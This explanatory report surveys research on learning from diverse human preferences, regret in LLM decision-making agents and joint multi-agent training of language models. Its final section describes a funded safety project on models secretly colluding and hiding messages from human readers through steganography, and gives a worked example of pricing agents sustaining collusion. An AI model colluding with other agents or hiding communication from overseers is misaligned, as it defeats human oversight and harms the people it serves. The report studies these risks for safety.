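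They first showed how easily a labeler can manipulate the outcome when labelers only compare answers. Suppose one labeler values only the first of two features and another values only the second. Answer *a* has 0.5 of each feature, while answer *b* has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. With honest feedback, the two labelers' rewards add up to 1 for *a* and 0.75 for *b*. If the first labeler pretends to dislike the second feature, the total for *a* falls to 0.5, *b* wins, and the first labeler's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

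Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that if a method without payments always makes honesty the best strategy, then with ten labelers it can achieve, in the worst case, no more than a tenth of the best possible total reward. Their own method reduces the benefit of lying to nearly nothing without eliminating it. It takes the median of the labelers' estimated weights on each feature, so that one extreme report can't move the result far, and it allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Under an extra assumption about which policies are available, the gain from lying shrinks as each labeler supplies more data, and the result approaches the best policy as both the data per labeler and the number of labelers grow.

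### Who said what

Park and colleagues can learn personal rewards only if they know which person made each comparison. Many datasets pool the choices of anonymous labelers, and several later results show how much is lost by pooling them.

Suppose 70% of people prefer *A* by 1 and 30% prefer *B* by 5. *B*'s average reward is higher by 0.8, but *A* wins about 51% of the comparisons. If instead everyone preferred *A* by 0.055, *A* would also win about 51%. The anonymous data are the same in both cases, but the average reward favours *B* in the first and *A* in the second. Shirali and colleagues proved that in general nobody can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

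σ flattens out, so people's choices barely show how strong a strong preference is. Someone who prefers *B* by 5 picks it 99% of the time, hardly more often than someone who prefers it by 3. *The Sign Estimator*, a paper from ICML 2026, likewise finds that standard fitting gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

Standard methods instead learn something close to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks an answer by how often it beats the alternatives. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first scores long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second reverses the scores for long and short. The third scores medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but medium ones win just over half of their comparisons against each, so training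 favours medium summaries, which no reader scores above 1. The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developers include. Shirali and colleagues estimated that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking of answers for 306 of 1,519 Pew survey questions, and the top choice for 136.

Knowing only that two comparisons came from the same person allows a partial correction. If every type of user labelled every question, Shirali and colleagues could learn the right policy even with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. But they proved that, with more than three types, any such direct method must discard every question on which the types disagree. They suggest learning a reward model for each type and averaging the results, which is close to what Park and colleagues had proposed.

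Another approach is to ask each person to pick a favourite from three answers instead of two. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Every comparison between two answers then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone chose at random. With three answers, the pattern of choices can reveal the hidden types, provided that rewards are linear and the answers vary enough.

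For instance, if half the people score long, medium and short answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half reverse the scores, medium answers would be the favourite about 12% of the time, compared with a third of the time among people who choose at random. Chidambaram and colleagues also let labelers belong partly to several clusters, whereas Park and colleagues assign each labeler to only one. A labeler whose choices fit two types therefore counts towards both.

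Response times also help reveal preferences, because people tend to decide faster when they feel strongly. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that, in a linear model, choices and response times together are enough to recover the population's average preference. In the example above, the 30% who strongly prefer *B* would stand out because they choose faster.

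Some disagreement doesn't reflect lasting preferences. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) point out in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that a 50–50 split can arise because everyone is undecided, because two camps have firm and opposite views, or because people would rather answer "neither" but don't have that option. Asking the same person twice identifies the firm camps, whose members repeat their answers, while the undecided change theirs half the time. Adding a "neither" button identifies people who chose only because they had to. A developer could then average out the noise from the undecided, personalise for the two camps, and ask the others for more detail. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, and they assume that a person's second answer is independent of the first. Real labelers may remember their first answer, which would make them look firmer than they are.

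## Language models as decision-makers: regret, joint training and collusion

RLHF treats each answer as a separate decision. An LLM agent is a language model that makes a series of decisions, and other agents may react to them. In his papers on such agents, Zhang mostly measures success by regret, which is the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

### What regret measures

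Suppose an agent plays *T* rounds. In round *t* it chooses action *a* with probability $\pi_t(a)$, and the action costs $\ell_t(a)$. Then

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a \pi_t(a)\,\ell_t(a)-\min_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a).$$

A learner is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than *T* for every possible sequence of losses, so its average regret goes to zero.

Keeping regret low is harder than it sounds. Suppose there are two actions, and an opponent always puts a loss of 10 on the one the model commits to and 0 on the other. After 100 rounds the model has lost 1,000. The losses on the two actions also add up to 1,000, so choosing the better one every round would have lost at most 500, and the model's regret is at least 500. However the model picks its actions, its average regret stays at least 5 a round, no matter how many rounds it plays.

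Randomising solves the problem. Suppose the learner starts at 50–50 and then slightly favours whichever action has the lower total loss, while the opponent puts the 10 on the likelier action. In the first round the learner loses 5 on average. In the second it plays the other action 55% of the time, the opponent puts the 10 there, and the learner loses 5.5 on average. The two actions' total losses are now equal, and the pattern repeats. After 100 rounds the learner has lost 525 on average and each fixed action has lost 500, so regret is 25. Over 10,000 rounds, if the learner plays the favoured action only 50.5% of the time, regret is 250, so average regret per round falls from 0.25 to 0.025. This rule is a version of follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), a standard no-regret algorithm.

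Regret also connects single agents to games. If all the players in a repeated game are no-regret, the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. To see why, suppose one past round is picked at random and everyone repeats what they did in it. The round number acts as a shared signal, like the traffic light at the crossing. A player who switched to one fixed action instead would gain, on average, at most their regret divided by *T*, the number of rounds, and this bound goes to zero as *T* grows. The guarantee covers only the average over all rounds, so play in the latest rounds may still cycle.

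### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, which appeared at ICLR 2025, mainly tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7b and Llama-3-70B. Each round, the researchers gave the model the losses from all earlier rounds and asked it to assign a probability to each action. They told the model to use this history, but didn't explain how or mention regret. In games, they gave the model what each of its own actions would have earned in past rounds, but never the payoff table.

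The researchers ran six standard two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, 20 times each. They also generated 100 random games, half with three players and half with four. In every type of game, the models' regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds and was often lower than FTRL's.

Results were less favourable in longer runs. The researchers estimated how fast regret grew over 500 rounds with changing losses, using a growth rate of $T^{\beta}$, where β below 1 suggests no-regret behaviour. They compared GPT-4o with FTRL and with follow-the-perturbed-leader (FTPL), which adds random noise to each action's total loss and plays the action with the lowest result.

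| Losses | GPT-4o | FTRL | FTPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Sine wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Doubling the number of rounds multiplies regret by 1.8 with an exponent of 0.85, and by 1.5 with an exponent of 0.60. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-4o only each action's total loss instead of the full history, which put it at a disadvantage. Its estimate for the linear trend is also too uncertain to mean much (p = 0.5).

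The most informative tests are the two that GPT-4 failed. One used the opponent described above, who assigns a loss of 10 to the likelier action. In the other, one action had a loss between 9 and 10, the other had a loss of 25/*t* (capped at 10), and the actions swapped losses every round. In 20 runs of each test, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo showed statistical evidence of sublinear regret. GPT-4 did well on a more regular alternating sequence because it used the pattern to predict the next loss. Low regret on a predictable sequence can therefore come from good forecasting, which doesn't protect against an unpredictable opponent. A no-regret learner must achieve sublinear regret on every sequence, so success on the easy ones is weak evidence that a model is one.

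Zhang and his co-authors suggested how ordinary training might produce low regret. Suppose the training text contains noisy evidence about what people like, followed by what they chose. The researchers proved that, if the noise is Gaussian, a model that predicts such text perfectly will behave like FTPL. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training data looked like this. A model of behaviour based on this idea matched GPT-4's choices where GPT-4 had low regret, but not in the two cases where GPT-4 failed.

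### Training on regret

The same paper proposed a remedy, a training objective called regret-loss. Ideally, training would minimise the model's regret on the worst possible sequence of losses, but finding that sequence is usually too hard. The researchers instead sample *N* sequences, compute the model's regret $R_j$ on each, and give more weight to the bad ones. In a simple version, the quantity to minimise is the expected value of

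$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j\,R_j^{\,k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j^{\,k}}.$$

If the regrets on two sequences are 1 and 3, this is 2.5 for *k* = 1 and 2.99 for *k* = 5, which is close to the worst case of 3. Nobody has to label the correct action in each round, because simple addition shows which fixed action would have been best once a sequence is over.

The researchers also analyzed this training for a very small model with one layer of linear self-attention, a stripped-down form of the mechanism that language models use to combine earlier parts of their input. They proved that with *N* = 1, squared regret and suitably symmetric random losses, the best possible parameters turn the model into FTRL, which adds up past losses and moves in the opposite direction. The theorem covers decisions that are points in a ball, rather than probabilities over a list of actions, and it doesn't guarantee that training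 will find the best parameters. In experiments, small transformers trained this way matched FTRL on the two sequences where GPT-4 had failed, but GPT-4 still had lower regret in repeated games.

Park and Ozdaglar extended this without Zhang in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (July 2026). They treated probabilities over actions and showed that a well-known no-regret rule is a stationary point of the training objective, meaning that the gradient is zero there, but not necessarily that it is the best setting. They also trained on swap regret, which measures how much better the learner would have done by, say, playing *B* every time it played *A*. Players with no swap regret reach a stricter kind of equilibrium.

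Regret-loss is awkward to use on a full language model, whose decisions are part of the text it generates word by word. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a simpler method in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, which was later accepted to ICML 2026. They have the model play the same scenario many times, keep the runs with the lowest regret, and fine-tune the model on those runs, including the reasoning it wrote along the way. Then they repeat the process with the improved model. They can compute regret because they set the rewards themselves. The method doesn't require an expert algorithm for the model to copy, and it works through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for closed models.

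A run can have low regret through luck, for instance by betting on the best action from the start. The best action differs between scenarios and the model can't know it in advance, but across many scenarios it can learn how to respond to past rewards. In an idealised one-layer case, the researchers proved that imitating the best choice in hindsight again produces FTRL.

To train GPT-4o mini, they had the model itself generate scenarios from their prompts, such as a software startup choosing between a subscription, a one-time price and a free basic version. They drew the rewards separately, so that the story gave no clue to the best action. They trained the model on 15-round problems and tested it on 25 rounds, with these results (average regret, then the worst run):

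| Rewards | Before training | After training | FTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 27.4, 57.4 | 25.6, 53.3 | 27.2, 39.6 |
| Uniform | 22.3, 70.8 | 17.1, 39.7 | 24.2, 39.2 |
| Sine wave | 11.2, 40.6 | 9.8, 39.6 | 11.3, 38.1 |

The trained model beat FTRL on average, though not in its worst runs. The smaller Gemma-2-9b also improved, but its worst runs still had about 2 to 2.5 times as much regret as FTRL's.

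In those tests the model was told what every action would have earned. The evidence is weaker for bandit problems, in which an agent sees only the reward of the action it chose and so has to explore. Over 100 rounds, training cut GPT-4o mini's worst regret from 173 to 144, but the overall difference in final regret wasn't significant at the 5% level (p = 0.089). For Gemma and Qwen3-8B, p was 0.28. GPT-4o mini did choose more sensibly after training. It tried all the actions early and then concentrated on the good ones, whereas before it had kept spreading its choices across all of them. Some of the written reasoning also improved. Before training, Qwen3-8B's reasoning described rewards of 7.46, 4.42 and 0.77 as "consistent". In a similar situation after training, its reasoning mentioned the high variability, and it tried another action.

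In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents* (2026), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues also studied why language models explore too little and fail to act on what they know. All the regret figures above are for models released between 2023 and 2025. Park and Ozdaglar wrote in July 2026 that "current" models still struggle with such tasks, but the studies they cite are from 2024 and 2025. The sources used here contain no regret measurements for the much stronger models of late 2026.

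### Learning from rankings

All these methods assume that the agent or its trainer sees numerical rewards. People often find it easier to rank options than to score them, which is why RLHF uses comparisons. In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a learner that sees only rankings can still be no-regret.

If each ranking reflects only the current round, no learner can guarantee that its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Suppose rankings are nearly noise-free and *A* comes first in 200 rounds out of 300. If *A* wins those rounds by 0.1 and loses the others by 1, *B* is better overall by 80. If every margin is 1, *A* is better by 100. The learner gets the same rankings in both cases, so in at least one of them its regret must grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

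No-regret learning can become possible if people rank options by their average experience so far. An average over many rounds changes slowly, so the learner can pool recent rankings and see how often two options trade places. The closer their averages are, the more often they swap, so the learner can estimate the gap between them. Liu and colleagues proved that the learner can then achieve no regret against any sequence of losses. This works only if the rankings are somewhat noisy. If they are almost perfectly consistent, the options never trade places, and no-regret learning becomes impossible again.

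That result assumes people rank every option in every round. If they rank only a few, or judge each round separately, the learner also needs the true values to change slowly. This requirement is reasonable in a game, because when all players adjust their strategies gradually, the conditions each one faces also change slowly. If all players use the proposed algorithms, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

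The researchers applied the method to a simulated service that sends each user's question to one of four language models and learns from the user's rankings. The service's average regret fell over time. A reward model stood in for the user, so the test doesn't show how the method would perform with real people.

### Training models together

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) applied multi-agent reinforcement learning to language models that solve problems as a group. Each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own over several turns, and a majority vote decides the final answer. Untrained models often gain nothing from the extra turns.

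In MAPoRL, a separate verifier model estimates how likely each answer is to be right. If $V_{t,a}$ is its score for agent *a* in turn *t*, and there are *A* agents, the agent's reward for that turn is

$$\frac{V_{t,a}+\sum_{t'>t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,\frac{1}{A}\sum_{j}V_{t',j}}{\sum_{t'\ge t}\gamma^{\,t'-t}}.$$

An agent thus earns credit for everyone's later answers as well as its own current one. With two agents, two turns and γ = 1, a first answer that scores 0.2 but helps the pair reach 0.9 and 0.7 on the second turn, an average of 0.8, earns (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5. A safer first answer that scores 0.4 but leaves both agents at 0.5 earns (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45.

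Park and colleagues argue that the models have to learn together. In a simplified game, they paired a learner with a fixed partner that cooperated 50 to 70% of the time, and the learner's best response was mostly to work alone. When both agents adapted, they cooperated much more. Here the non-stationarity of Zhang's earlier work helps, because each agent's changing behaviour gives the other a reason to change.

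The main experiments used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. After training on a language-inference task, three copies of the model discussed school mathematics problems. Their accuracy rose from 67.7% in the first turn to 72.0% in the third, while that of untrained copies fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. When the tasks were reversed, the trained copies rose from 48.2% to 50.7% and the untrained ones fell to 46.8%. Models trained on mathematics did no better than untrained ones when they answered mathematics questions alone, so the training seems to have improved how they used each other's answers rather than their knowledge of mathematics.

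The researchers also tried fine-tuning a model on the best 1,280 of 12,800 discussions between untrained models, but accuracy in the third turn fell by about 11 percentage points. This is puzzling because fine-tuning on selected runs worked in the later post-training paper. One possible reason is that the later method repeats the selection and fine-tuning, so the model learns from its own improving behaviour, whereas the discussions all came from models that were poor at discussing. The tasks also differ, so comparing the two papers can't confirm this explanation.

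### Collusion and hidden communication

If joint training can teach models to help each other, it might also teach them to work together against the people they serve. The MAPoRL paper warns that the method could cause harm by helping malicious agents collaborate with others.

In September 2025, Zhang received an award from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for a project on this problem. According to UMIACS's *Zhang Receives Award from Open Philanthropy to Enhance Safety in Generative-AI Agents* (2025), he plans to study whether collusion, in which models secretly coordinate towards shared goals, can emerge without anyone training for it. He will also study whether steganography can emerge in the same way, with models hiding information for each other in messages that look ordinary to human readers. The project also covers how training several models together can amplify collusion,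 and how to prevent it.

Regret can help with part of this. Suppose two pricing agents each earn 3 a round by keeping prices high. An agent that undercuts the other earns 5, and if both undercut, each earns 1. After 100 rounds of high prices, each agent has earned 300 but would have earned 500 by always undercutting the prices the other actually charged. Its regret is 200 and grows by 2 every round, so two no-regret agents wouldn't sustain this arrangement. But a reward that depends on the group's success, as in MAPoRL, can remove the incentive to undercut. Regret is also calculated only from actions and payoffs, so it can't show what the agents' messages mean.

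Zhang told UMIACS that when models interact with each other and with people, "they can develop subtle communication strategies that we might not expect". He described the project as a way to observe those strategies, understand when collusion arises and find ways to prevent it. He said it was "critical" to ensure that AI systems communicate safely and reliably.

This report's sources contain no published results from the project. The DBLP bibliography *Kaiqing Zhang* lists no 2025 paper with "collusion" in its title, which is unsurprising for a project funded that autumn. The post-training paper acknowledges the award, but it is about agents that make decisions on their own.

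Apart from the UMIACS interview and the short warning in the MAPoRL paper, these sources include no public statement by Zhang on the risks of AI, and none on AI regulation. They also don't show him signing an open letter on either subject. They aren't a complete record of his talks and interviews, so he may have discussed either subject elsewhere.
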